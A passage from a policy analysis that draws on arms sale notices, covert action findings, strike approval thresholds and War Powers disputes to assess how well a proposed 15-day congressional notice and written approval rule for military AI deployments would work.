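| 1 May 2026 | Israel, Qatar, Kuwait, UAE | Missiles, air defence and a command system, worth more than $8.6 billion |

In December 2023, PBS News' *The Biden administration once again bypasses Congress on an emergency weapons sale* (2023) described these emergency declarations as rare. The Trump administration later used them for more than $32 billion of sales in eight weeks, during the war with Iran and the first weeks of a ceasefire. Congress was already reviewing some of the packages for the Gulf states, but others had not been submitted, according to Mediaite's *Trump Admin Uses Wartime Powers to Sidestep Congress*.

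Iran was attacking the Gulf states in March, so the claim of an emergency had a real basis then. It was weaker on 1 May, more than three weeks after a fragile ceasefire took effect. Such a claim is most convincing for munitions that the United States can ship from existing stocks. It is less convincing for a large radar or a new command system, which can take years to build and install, because waiving a month's review would make little difference to when the buyer could use it. Reuters' *US bypasses congressional review for military sales of $8.6 billion* (2026) lists a $2.5 billion command system for Kuwait and $4 billion of support to replenish Qatar's Patriot air defences. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to the bombs for Israel because the administration had claimed to be fully prepared for the war. He said the emergency was "of the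 Trump administration's own creation".

The same thing could easily happen with military AI. S. 4656 also lets the executive decide what counts as extraordinary. Commanders will most want new targeting software during a war, when nearly every deployment can look urgent, so the exception might cover most of the deployments that members of Congress would want to question.

### Withholding the Defense Secretary's travel money

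If notice and votes do not give Congress enough leverage, withholding money might. Congress tried this in the FY2026 NDAA, in a dispute over American strikes on boats allegedly carrying drugs. The first strike, on 2 September 2025, included a follow-up attack that killed two survivors. Members of the armed services committees wanted the unedited videos and the orders behind the strikes. The law let Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office spend "not more than 75 percent" of its travel money for the year until he supplied them, as quoted in NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*.

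Congress got some access to the full video of the September strike, but much less than it had asked for. On 12 December Schumer, Jeffries and colleagues (2025), writing as "some of the few members" who had seen it, asked Hegseth to make it available to every member. Four days later he agreed to show it to the armed services committees, with a briefing from Admiral Frank Bradley, who had overseen the operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers* (2025). The showing was set for 17 December, but Hegseth refused to release the video to the public. Six months later Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) mentioned only the showing to members of the two committees, so the video had apparently still not been made available to every member.

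The Washington Times (2025) credited the pressure on Hegseth's budget. That is plausible, but the President did not sign the NDAA until 18 December, so at most the threat of a limit worked. Hegseth was also under pressure from the press and congressional leaders, and Trump had publicly supported releasing the video. We can't separate the effect of the budget threat from the effects of these other factors.

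The limit had little visible effect after it became law. In June 2026, Copp and Robertson reported in *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack* that lawmakers had been seeking the complete video for months, and that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the spending threshold. In September, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained of a "staggering lack of transparency" over the strikes (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, *Smith Statement on One Year of SOUTHCOM Boat Strikes*, 2026). Smith is a political opponent of the administration, but the Republican-led Senate committee had also lost patience by then.

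The design of the limit may explain much of this. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, so an office that spends its travel money evenly does not reach 75 per cent until the end of June. It can then travel less for three months and start again with the next year's budget. If the Pentagon's lawyers decided that one showing of one video met the condition, the limit never applied.

The Senate committee's version of the FY2027 NDAA, which is not law, would be harder to wait out. It would withhold 75 per cent of the travel money, and the remaining quarter, spent at an even pace, would run out at the end of December. The conditions would include unedited footage of all the boat strikes, civilian-harm investigations into three strikes in Yemen and the one on the school in Minab, and information about how the department notifies Congress of sensitive operations. The limit would also affect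 Hegseth's deputy and anyone else in his office who needs to travel. The House committee's version would again withhold only 25 per cent.

The Senate text contains a separate limit on travel by the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, according to the contents list published by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, so members evidently consider this kind of pressure suitable for officials other than Hegseth. Under the Coons–Reed bill, that under secretary would verify AI systems.

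Withholding travel money is convenient because it annoys senior officials without putting troops at risk, so members of both parties can vote for it. But officials can live with that loss, and cutting off money for the activity itself would hurt more. Smith, who is due to chair the committee from January, said Democrats could pass a measure barring funds for the boat strikes, according to Raw Story's *‘Ugly fight’ looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth’s deadly secret* (2026). He expects Trump to veto it, and overriding the veto would take the two-thirds majorities that Congress failed to reach in 1986 and 2019.

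The annual spending bills are more promising. The military cannot lawfully spend money that Congress has not provided, so here the President needs a majority in Congress. He could still veto a whole spending bill over one restriction and blame Congress for the resulting shutdown. Members would have to care enough about the restriction to take that risk.

### What a 15-day notice on military AI would lack

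S. 4656 adopts the shortest waiting period in the arms sales law but omits most of what has made that law useful. It has no informal review before the notice, no fast procedure for disapproving a deployment and no funding that depends on compliance. Members who object could introduce an ordinary bill, which opponents in the Senate could filibuster. They would have 15 days, about half the time Congress needed in 1986, when it had a fast procedure and large majorities.

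Arms sales also give members chances to act after the formal wait. Congress can pass a law against a sale at any time until delivery, and the leaders of either foreign affairs committee can ask for another notice at least 30 days before shipment. A targeting program, by contrast, might go into use on the sixteenth day. But the program would still belong to the American military or run under its contracts, so Congress could later order the department to stop using it, which it can't do with missiles that already belong to Saudi Arabia.

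The older law also handles upgrades better. If a weapon becomes more capable or its technology more sensitive before delivery, the President must report the change at least 45 days beforehand, and large upgrades require a new formal notice. This duty lasts for 10 years after the original notice. S. 4656 imposes no such duty, although developers can change software far more often than a manufacturer can redesign a missile.

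On this record, a 15-day notice would let the armed services committees ask questions and sometimes win a concession from a department that wanted to avoid a dispute. It would very rarely stop a deployment the President was determined to make. Congress could strengthen the notice requirement by barring the use of funds to operate a high-consequence application until the notice period had ended. A department that deployed an application without notice would then be spending money unlawfully, which is more serious than missing a reporting deadline. Congress would also need to limit the exception for urgent cases, perhaps by requiring an emergency deployment to end after 30 days unless the Secretary had sent the full notice by then.

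The State Department probably holds the best evidence on how effective notice is without such a sanction. Its records of informal notices since 2012 should show which sales drew a hold, how long each hold lasted, what changed, and when the department went ahead despite the hold. Researchers could compare sales of similar weapons to the same buyer, with and without a hold. For the travel limit, they would need the office's monthly spending and the date each video or document reached the committees. If material tended to arrive as spending neared the limit, that would be good evidence that the limit had an effect.

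If Congress required the AI notice, two figures would be worth collecting from the start: the share of notices that arrived after deployment under the urgent exception, and the share of advance notices after which the department changed the safeguards, mission or date. To avoid objections, the department might make changes before sending a notice, so auditors would also have to compare the notice with earlier drafts of the deployment plan.

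## Does a signature create responsibility? Covert action and secret programmes

Senator Slotkin argues for written approval on the grounds that whoever signs will have to answer for the result. Covert action is the hardest test of that idea, because the law requires the President's signature. The law also requires notice to Congress, so covert action is subject to both of the controls that S. 4656 would apply to military AI.

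A *covert action* is an operation meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without revealing the American government's role. Secretly arming a rebel group qualifies, but spying doesn't, because its main purpose is to collect information. Before a covert action begins, the President must sign a *finding*, a document stating his judgement that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.

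### The first findings

In 1970 President Nixon told the head of the CIA, at a private meeting, to arrange a coup in Chile before Salvador Allende could become president. In *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a history published by the CIA's own research centre, Snider found no sign in the agency's records that it had told any of its oversight committees about the plan. A Senate committee under Frank Church later investigated plots to kill foreign leaders and found no "paper trail" showing that Eisenhower or Kennedy had authorised an assassination, although the CIA believed it was following the wishes of "the highest levels of the US government". The lack of a record could protect a president, because it was hard to tell whether he had given the order or the agency had misread him.

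Congress responded to the disclosures about Chile with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of December 1974. It required the President to find personally that each covert operation was important to national security, and to give "timely notice" to the appropriate committees. Six committees qualified at first, and eight after each chamber created an intelligence committee.

The CIA considered briefing eight committees unworkable, and the committees got little from the briefings. A former staff director of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told a historian that those briefed were all "established eunuchs". He said the briefings went only to the chairman, the senior minority member and one or two aides, who could not repeat what they heard.

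The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 narrowed notice to the two intelligence committees and let the President tell only eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. President Carter had recently run two secret rescue operations in Iran without telling any committee beforehand. Most members of the intelligence committees said they understood why, but Senator Birch Bayh suggested informing a smaller group next time, "so at least somebody in the oversight mechanism" would know.

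### What members changed, and what they missed

Notice under Hughes-Ryan soon helped to end an operation. In July 1975 President Ford signed a finding to support two groups fighting in Angola, and the CIA briefed the committees. Senator Dick Clark heard the briefing, but he learned only by travelling to Africa that South Africa's apartheid government was backing one of the same groups. He proposed a ban on funding the operation, which Ford signed into law in February 1976. According to Snider, Congress had never before ended a covert action by denying it funds.

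In 1983 senators changed a finding before President Reagan signed it. The Senate Intelligence Committee wanted a clearer statement of aims before it would vote more money for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Reagan discussed a new finding with key senators and signed it on 19 September. CIA officers would no longer take part in paramilitary operations themselves, and the aims now included bringing Nicaragua into negotiations. The two intelligence committees then capped the year's spending at $24 million and barred the CIA from adding to that from its reserve fund.

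Within months the administration had stepped up the attacks, and the CIA was helping to mine Nicaraguan harbours. Its director, William Casey, had mentioned the mines at two committee hearings, but the committee's Republican chairman, Barry Goldwater, was still surprised when the *Wall Street Journal* reported the CIA's role. Most members thought the mining was virtually an act of war and deserved more than a passing mention. The Senate condemned it by 84 votes to 12, Casey apologised, and in October 1984 Congress banned all military support for the contras.

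A broad finding can also outlast the operation it first described. Hughes-Ryan covered even minor covert actions, and in 1978 the CIA's deputy director complained that the law had left the agency's capability "moribund". The committees agreed to accept "general" findings for routine, low-risk work, such as propaganda against communism. This was sensible, since a president can't seriously consider hundreds of small projects, but it meant one signature could cover activities he had never examined.

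Even a finding for a single country could cover very different operations. In January 1980 Carter approved arming the Afghan resistance, and the CIA supplied Soviet-made weapons to hide the American role. Six years later Reagan used the same finding to send American Stinger missiles, which made that role almost impossible to deny. Casey told only the leaders and staff directors of the intelligence committees, two days after the decision. The committees had been considering the missiles for a year, so the idea did not surprise them, and neither held a follow-up hearing.

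Members who hear about an operation may also want to expand it. Charles Wilson, a Texas congressman on the defence appropriations subcommittee, added $40 million to the Afghan programme, mostly for an anti-aircraft gun that the CIA thought unsuitable. An article republished by the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights argues that the intelligence committees never used their powers to stop or seriously change the CIA's later programme in Syria. The article relies on press investigations and memoirs, which could easily miss objections that members raised in private.

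### Arms for Iran

In November 1985 White House staff helped Israel ship American-made HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran, despite a US embargo on arms sales to the country. They hoped to free Americans held hostage in the Middle East. The CIA took part without a written finding, then asked for one to approve its actions retroactively. Reagan signed it on 5 December, according to *Paul B. Thompson*, a chapter of the final report by Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair.

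John Poindexter, the new national security adviser, disliked the December finding because it made the policy look like a simple trade of arms for hostages. Reagan signed a broader draft on 6 January 1986 and the final version on 17 January. Poindexter kept all three findings in one envelope and did not distribute copies to the State Department, the Defense Department or the CIA, though three CIA officials were allowed to read the final version.

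The need for a finding did bring lawyers into the discussion. On 16 January the attorney general, the defence secretary and the CIA's director and general counsel met in Poindexter's office. They asked whether the arms embargo was still in force and whether Iran was on the list of states sponsoring terrorism. Around this time the CIA's general counsel and Paul Thompson, Poindexter's legal adviser, also discussed withholding notice of a finding from Congress. Legal review made the officials aware of the law, but the sales went ahead.

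The administration kept the January finding from the intelligence committees for more than nine months, until a Lebanese publication exposed the sales on 3 November. During that period Casey, who already knew about the missiles for Iran, reportedly agreed to give the Senate committee prior notice whenever a continuing operation was to supply significant military equipment for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

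On 21 November, as Attorney General Edwin Meese began an inquiry, Poindexter tore up the December finding in front of his aide Oliver North. He later testified that he had thought the finding "politically embarrassing". In testimony reproduced by Brown University, he also recalled one or possibly two other findings of "a retroactive nature".

Poindexter's decision to destroy the paper is good evidence that the signature mattered. It tied the President to a policy his staff wanted to describe differently. The facts still came out because the CIA had the draft and Poindexter admitted destroying the original when he testified under immunity, but investigators should not have to depend on either.

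Officials could also use the law to identify clearly what had gone wrong. Meese told colleagues that the 1985 shipment was illegal because there had been no finding, according to notes by the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1993). Meese added that Reagan hadn't known about the shipment, which Walsh considered a false account of what Meese had been told.

Reagan admitted signing the January finding but later claimed that he had never read it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair*. An under secretary who approved a targeting program could likewise claim never to have read a 200-page test report. A signature is better evidence of responsibility if the signer also has to record, in his own words, which risks he accepted and why.

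Officials had also diverted profits from the arms sales to the contras, despite the ban. The congressional committees that investigated found "secrecy, deception, and disdain for the law", according to HISTORY.com's *Congress issues final report on Iran-Contra scandal* (2009). The Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* reports no credible evidence that Reagan broke a criminal statute, but says his disregard for laws, including the duty to notify Congress, encouraged subordinates to evade them. Few people faced lasting legal consequences. Juries convicted Poindexter and North, but appeals judges overturned the verdicts because the two men's immunised testimony to Congress had tainted the trials. President George H. W. Bush pardoned two other defendants before they could be tried, according to the National Archives.

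The convictions Walsh lists were mostly for lying to Congress, withholding information, destroying records and financial crimes, and none was simply for failing to send a notice. That record gives some support to Roberto González's doubt that officials would face serious punishment under the AI bills. An under secretary is easier to hold to account than a president, though, because a committee can call him to testify and the President can dismiss him without a constitutional crisis.

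### What the 1991 act repaired

Bush vetoed the first attempt at reform. According to Conner's *Intelligence Oversight*, this was the first time a president had vetoed an intelligence authorisation bill. He signed a nearly identical bill on 14 August 1991. The present rules are in the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. 3093), and several correspond to failures in the Iran affair.

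| What happened in 1985–86 | What the law now requires |
|---|---|
| Reagan approved the first sales orally | A written finding; in an emergency, a record made at the time and a written finding within 48 hours |
| The December finding approved a shipment that had already taken place | No retroactive findings, apart from that 48-hour allowance |
| Israel and private dealers helped carry out the policy | The finding must specify whether outsiders will play a significant part |
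| Poindexter kept the findings in an envelope | Each intelligence committee's chair receives a signed copy |
| Congress learned of the sales from the press | Written notice before the action begins, with two exceptions |

A finding also cannot authorise anything that violates the Constitution or a statute. Another section bars the government from spending money on a covert action until there is a finding. This ban depends only on the finding, so the government can still spend the money if the notice to Congress is late.

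Under the first exception, the President may limit notice to eight leaders when this is "essential" because of extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests. They are the Speaker, the House minority leader, the Senate majority and minority leaders, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He can add other congressional leaders.

The second exception covers operations that the President tells nobody in Congress about beforehand. He must then inform the full intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. The statute's 48-hour deadline applies only to writing the finding. A House committee led by Otis Pike recommended in 1976 that Congress be told within 48 hours of an operation's start, but the law still sets no such limit, so a president determined to wait can argue about what "timely" means. Carter's officials informed the committees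 as soon as they could after the Iran rescues, whereas Reagan's kept the arms sales from them for months.

The statute deals better with operations that change, because the President must report any significant change or new undertaking in writing, just as he reports a finding. S. 4656 has no equivalent requirement. In deciding what is significant under the statute, the President must consider the risk to life, the money involved and the damage that exposure might do to diplomatic relations. A decision like the one to send Stingers would probably qualify.

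### Telling only eight leaders

Limited notice keeps a secret among fewer people but leaves them with less help. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) reports that critics object because the eight congressional leaders notified cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Supporters reply that the leaders can still object directly to the President or use Congress's power over the budget.

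The budget gives congressional leaders only a weak check on covert action. The CIA generally pays for the start of an operation from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year. Leaders who disliked an operation could urge their committees not to refill the fund, but they would have to tell those committees enough about it to persuade them. By then, the operation might already have been running for months.

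Going public is harder still, because a member can't start a public debate about an operation the public doesn't know about without exposing it. In March 1986 Lee Hamilton, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, published a letter in the *Washington Post* opposing secret military aid to Angolan rebels. He was hardly revealing the idea, since the rebels' leader had already come to the United States to lobby for help. Hamilton then proposed barring the aid until Congress had debated it in public, and lost by 229 votes to 186.

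The executive branch may also use the restricted channel for programmes it was not meant to cover. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the nominee for director of national intelligence, told senators that neither the CIA's interrogation programme nor a post-2001 surveillance programme was covert action. According to the Federation of American Scientists, this means that neither should have been disclosed only to the eight leaders, though it notes that other official accounts of the interrogation programme conflict with Blair's.

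In 2010 Congress tightened the rules. The President must now give his reasons for limited notice in writing, and all members of the intelligence committees must receive a general description of what he has withheld. Within 180 days he must either give them full access or state in writing why the secrecy has to continue. He can keep renewing the restriction, but he must give written reasons each time.

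### Secret programmes at the Pentagon

Most military uses of AI would not need a presidential finding. The covert action law exempts "traditional" military activities and routine support for them, but does not define "traditional". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), advance notice is also not typical for sensitive military activities that support a larger operation. For some operations, a separate rule requires notice within 48 hours afterwards.

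The Defense Department maintains that its secret operations differ from the CIA's and do not need a presidential finding. But intelligence officials have conceded that the line between the two has blurred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Covert Action Policy May Need Updating, Says CRS*. The same AI tool could help choose targets for a CIA operation that requires the President's personal approval and for a military operation that does not.

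The Pentagon must give Congress advance notice of its most restricted projects, known as *special access programmes*. On top of the usual rules for secret information, these programmes limit knowledge of a project to a small list of people. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the department may not start one until 30 days after it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers.

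For the most sensitive programmes, the Secretary of Defense can leave details out of certain reports to the committees if including them would harm national security. He must decide this case by case, and give the omitted details and his reasons to each committee's chair and senior minority member. The 30-day wait still applies. The Code lists the annual reports on existing and new programmes as having ended in 2021, so the notice given before a programme starts may matter more now.

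Section 119 has no exception for urgent need, but a parallel rule for programmes under a different set of access controls does. According to PolicyRisk, the Secretary may start such a programme early if waiting would cause "exceptionally grave harm" to national security, but must notify the committees within 10 days and justify the decision. S. 4656 sets a lower threshold, "extraordinary circumstances", but would allow only 48 hours for the late notice.

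Secrecy is therefore not a good reason to reject a 15-day wait for AI, since the Pentagon already accepts twice that for its most secret projects. The comparison is less helpful on urgency, because a special access programme may take years to develop, so a month's delay at the start matters little, while a commander may want new software within a week.

The two notices also come at different stages. Notice at the start of a programme describes what the department hopes to build. A secret targeting program's purpose and error rate may have changed by the time it is ready for use, but section 119 does not require another 30-day wait before its first mission.

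### Reading a classified notice about AI

Even full access might not enable Congress to evaluate a technically complex notice. The Congressional Research Service reports the view that leaders' influence over a covert action depends at least as much on their capacity for oversight as on their legal powers. A senator can understand a plan to mine a harbour without an engineer's help, once someone draws attention to it. A table of test results for a targeting program is harder to judge, and probably few congressional staff have both the security clearance and the technical experience to do so.

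Suppose a notice reports that a program is 95 per cent accurate at recognising both military and civilian buildings. If the program screens 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military, it will flag about 95 of the military buildings and wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. More than four fifths of the buildings on its list would be civilian, even though the notice was accurate. A member of Congress who had to read the summary alone, without taking notes, might not think to ask how many real targets the program was likely to encounter, as someone with statistical training would.

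Casey mentioned the harbour mining to the committee twice but did not convey its significance. An AI notice could have the same flaw if it contained only a sentence about "expanded autonomy". Congress could therefore require the first page of each notice to explain in plain language what the system will do that earlier systems did not, and to give the worst result from its tests.

Committees would also need a way to check the answer. In 1984, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee worried that weapons meant for the Afghan resistance were disappearing on the way. A staff member went to Pakistan to trace the supply line, over the strenuous objections of CIA officers. For AI, a few cleared engineers working for the committees or the Government Accountability Office could similarly be allowed to examine the test data and run the program on cases the developer had not chosen. If the department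 limited a notice to committee leaders, those engineers should be among the first people the leaders could consult.

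## Does approval by a senior official change which strikes go ahead?

A presidential finding can cover a covert operation for years, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's permission for each strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Gordon (2003), in *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002*, reported that the commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and got approval for every one. His account drew on an internal military briefing and an interview with the allied air commander.

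Later accounts differ on the threshold. In 2009 Senator John Kerry asked the Pentagon about strikes expected to kill up to 50 civilians each, according to Common Dreams (2009). He cited the New York Times from the day Gordon's article appeared, so he had probably confused the number of strikes with the threshold. Human Rights Watch, which investigated the air war in 2003, also gives a threshold of 30, but it counts "casualties", which could include the wounded. It says Rumsfeld "reportedly" had to approve, so its account may not be independent confirmation.

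### What a 100 per cent approval rate can mean

Rumsfeld may have approved everything because he was never going to refuse. Or commanders may already have dropped the strikes he would have refused.

Some evidence suggests that strikes were screened at lower levels. A senior official at U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, told Human Rights Watch that planners began with more than 11,000 aim points. They threw out many and changed the plan for many others to reduce the danger to civilians. Officers briefed the 24 to 28 targets that still had high casualty estimates "all the way to Bush", and forces hit 20 of them. Going by Gordon's figures, few strikes seem to have reached the top. Allied aircraft carried out about 20,000 strikes, and Rumsfeld considered roughly one in 400.

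The two accounts don't fully match, since 20 is well short of 50. The official may have been describing only targets chosen before the war, or one target may have needed several strikes. He also did not explain what happened to the four to eight targets that forces did not hit. If President Bush turned some of them down, the need for his approval stopped a few strikes.

Fifty approvals in a row don't prove that an official would approve anything. An official with a 6 per cent chance of refusing each proposal would still approve 50 in a row about one time in 20. To tell whether Rumsfeld's approval was a real check, researchers would need the proposals that never reached him, with the reasons planners dropped or changed them. They would also need the estimates for strikes just under the threshold. A cluster at 28 or 29 expected deaths would suggest that commanders were adjusting plans or estimates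 to avoid asking him. The rule would have saved lives, even without a refusal, if they chose a smaller bomb or attacked at night, but not if they only made optimistic estimates. Comparing the estimates with the actual deaths would help show which they did.

Such a threshold works only if the casualty estimate is sound. The United States launched 50 hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. Human Rights Watch investigated four of them, which killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source said that Central Command had not made adequate casualty estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought it lacked time. A strike that should have gone to Rumsfeld for approval could therefore have been wrongly treated as below the threshold.

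Senior approval also did not make up for bad intelligence. Bush personally ordered the strike that opened the war, on a farm where American intelligence believed Saddam Hussein was meeting aides in a bunker. Gordon reported that there was no bunker, and Human Rights Watch counted 15 civilian casualties.

The military later set thresholds at other ranks. By 2016, the general commanding the war against Islamic State could order strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians without asking Central Command, according to a USA Today report relayed by Common Dreams (2016). Officials told the newspaper that looser rules had led to more civilian deaths. But records made after a strike can be as wrong as the estimate before it. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Finalist*, about a New York Times investigation, describes a July 2016 attack near the Syrian village of Tokhar in which American forces reported killing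 85 fighters but had hit houses.

### Four sets of rules outside war zones

Since 2013, presidents have raised and lowered the level at which officials decide on strikes in countries such as Yemen and Somalia, where the United States was not fighting a conventional war. The government has released redacted versions of the first three sets of rules. The fourth is known mainly from press reports.

| Rules | Who approved | On what standard |
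|---|---|---|
| Obama, May 2013 | The head of the agency carrying out the strike, after review by senior officials from several agencies; the President if they disagreed or the target was American | A continuing, imminent threat to Americans; near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt |
| Trump, October 2017 | Commanders, within plans for each country that the President had approved | No imminent threat needed; reasonable certainty about the target; normally near certainty about civilians |
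| Biden, October 2022 | The President, for each person added to the target list | Near certainty about both; strikes in self-defence or to defend partner forces exempt |
| Trump, February 2025 | Commanders | Reportedly a wider range of people as targets |

The U.S. carried out more strikes in Somalia when commanders could approve them than when the White House had to approve them. U.S. Africa Command reported 35 strikes there in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. The research group New America counted about 50 during Biden's four years in office, then more than 100 in 2025 alone.

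Those figures can't show whether the approval rules changed the number of strikes, because the wars were changing too. In Yemen, Central Command reported 131 strikes in 2017 and 36 in 2018, even though the rules had just been loosened. The campaign against al-Qaeda there had peaked in 2017. Trump withdrew most American troops from Somalia just before he left office in January 2021, which left fewer people to find targets or need protection. In 2025 American aircraft supported a new offensive against Islamic State in northern Somalia. A president who wants fewer strikes is also likely both to tighten the rules and to order fewer strikes, so the number might have fallen without the extra signatures.

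The best evidence that senior approval has changed which strikes went ahead comes from Biden's first months in office. In January 2021, he began requiring White House permission for most strikes while his staff wrote new rules. The White House reportedly refused several requests from Africa Command, and the United States carried out no strikes in Somalia for six months. When strikes resumed in July, the command acted under an exception that let it defend Somali partner forces without White House permission.

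Casualty counts are harder to use. The Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside active war zones from 2009 to 2015 killed between 64 and 116 civilians, or about 14 to 25 civilian deaths per 100 strikes. For 2016, the figure was one civilian death in 53 strikes. The drop is large, but the 2009 to 2015 figure covers years before and after the 2013 rules, and independent groups put the deaths much higher. Trump ended the annual public report in 2019, so no matching official count exists for the 2017 rules.

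### Two laws with a 48-hour deadline

Congress relies on notice after the fact and has not required the executive to seek its approval for individual strikes. Two laws set a 48-hour deadline for this notice, but they apply to different events.

| | 10 U.S.C. 130f | War Powers Resolution (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | An operation to kill or capture specific individuals, an operation in self-defence or defence of partners, or a rescue from hostile foreign forces | Sending forces into hostilities, or certain other deployments, without a declaration of war |
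| Who reports | The Secretary of Defense | The President |
| Who receives the report | The congressional defense committees | The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate |
| What follows | No vote or deadline | In the case of hostilities, withdrawal after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation, with up to 30 more days to leave safely |

The first law, section 130f, deals with single operations, and the second deals with wars. A drone strike on a named militant in Somalia falls under section 130f even if it lasts only a minute. Bombing an enemy army's ammunition depot during a declared war might fall under neither law.

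Congress has repeatedly changed section 130f since passing it in 2013. The original required only prompt notice, and Congress added the 48-hour limit in 2016. In 2020 the law still excluded every operation in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, which were among the places where American forces fought most (Brookings, 2020). Congress removed that exclusion in 2021. The U.S. Code still does not specify what a notice must contain. The Secretary writes the procedures and must tell the committees 14 days before changing them. A notice could therefore omit who approved the strike, how many civilians that person expected it to kill, and whether software recommended the target.

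The War Powers Resolution calls for the President to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", according to KIOS's *Why Congress rarely pushes back when presidents deploy military force* (2026), and its 60-day limit applies even if Congress does not vote to end the operation. If Congress does vote to end it, the President can veto the measure.

### Notice of the boat strikes

American forces first struck an alleged drug boat on 2 September 2025, and Trump reported the strike to Congress on 4 September, within the War Powers deadline. In his letter, in U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-92*, he wrote that the strike had taken place "at my direction" and in self-defence. McBrien (2025), in *Trump Offers First Legal Justification for Venezuela Boat Strike*, pointed out that this was the administration's first legal argument for the attack. The administration at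 least had to put that argument in writing to meet the deadline.

The letter also started the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock, which ran out on 3 November. That day a senior official argued that the limit did not apply because the strikes were not "hostilities". The official said the Resolution concerned putting American troops in harm's way, and drones were doing most of the firing from too far away for anyone to shoot back. Roll Call's *WH* (2025) reported that the Obama administration had made a similar argument about Libya in 2011. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* argued that continuing the strikes without authorisation would breach the law.

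The strikes had killed 64 people by the date when, according to the campaign's critics, the Resolution required it to stop. They had killed at least 246 by 30 November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea*, so about three quarters of the deaths came after the date the critics cite.

If hostilities exist only when American troops are in danger, as the official argued, the War Powers limit will cover less and less as machines take over the fighting. A long campaign by autonomous drones might never trigger it. Section 130f is better suited to such a campaign because it does not depend on risk to Americans. It should also cover the boat strikes, if "self-defence" means the same in that law as in Trump's letter. The public record does not show whether the Pentagon notified the committees of each strike.

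Members of Congress learned that strikes were happening, often from the military's own videos, but had more trouble learning why. In a closed meeting on 1 October 2025, the Pentagon's general counsel reportedly declined to give senators a written legal justification, according to Just Security. The next day the administration sent a confidential notice, under a different law, asserting an armed conflict. Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, had written to Hegseth twice asking for the orders, the legal reasoning and the list of designated groups. On 31 October the committee said it had received none of the documents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements*. A Pentagon spokeswoman replied that the department had made several available to the two senators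 and their staff the week before. Congress later tried to get more information by limiting Hegseth's travel money.

The boat strikes also offer a small test of whether the approver's rank matters. Trump said he had directed the first strike. From February 2026, military statements often named General Francis Donovan, the regional commander, as the one directing them. Just Security's *Timeline of Boat Strikes and Related Actions* lists 36 strikes up to 23 January, about one every four days, and 30 more up to 21 June, about one every five. If the decision moved down to Donovan, strikes did not become more frequent afterwards. But he may have been carrying out a standing order from the President, in which case the decision had largely stayed with Trump.

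### Votes after the notice

Congress has not stopped the boat campaign. In December 2025 the House rejected a resolution that would have directed the President to end hostilities with designated terrorist groups in the Western Hemisphere. In January, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to advance a ban on further military action in Venezuela without authorisation. Trump announced the next day that he had cancelled a second wave of attacks. He credited Venezuela's cooperation, although the vote may also have influenced him. Two Republican senators then changed sides, and Vice President Vance broke a 50–50 tie to defeat the measure. A House version failed on a 215–215 tie.

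Four senior House Democrats introduced another resolution against the boat strikes in September 2026. *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) says the administration still does not "meaningfully inform Congress" about its use of lethal force. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard admiral, argues that a united Congress could end the strikes through the NDAA. Bert is right that Congress has this power, but the votes so far show that it has been far from united.

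The Iran war followed a similar course on a much larger scale. Fighting began on 28 February 2026, and Trump notified Congress on 2 March. Within days, lawmakers voted down a resolution to halt the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had "overcomplied" with the law, while Senator Tim Kaine objected that the country should not be at war without a debate or vote.

The 60 days ended on 1 May. In letters that day, Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated" because a ceasefire had held since 7 April. He did not mention that American forces had fired on an Iranian-flagged cargo ship on 19 April, according to The Indian Express' *Trump tells Congress hostilities in Iran have ‘terminated’* (2026). Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reported that the strikes resumed in July and the administration sent a new notice.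 It was unclear whether the administration thought this started another 60 days, according to The Media Line's *President Trump Notifies Congress on US Strikes*. If a new notice does restart the count, a president could fight in stages for most of a year without reaching the limit.

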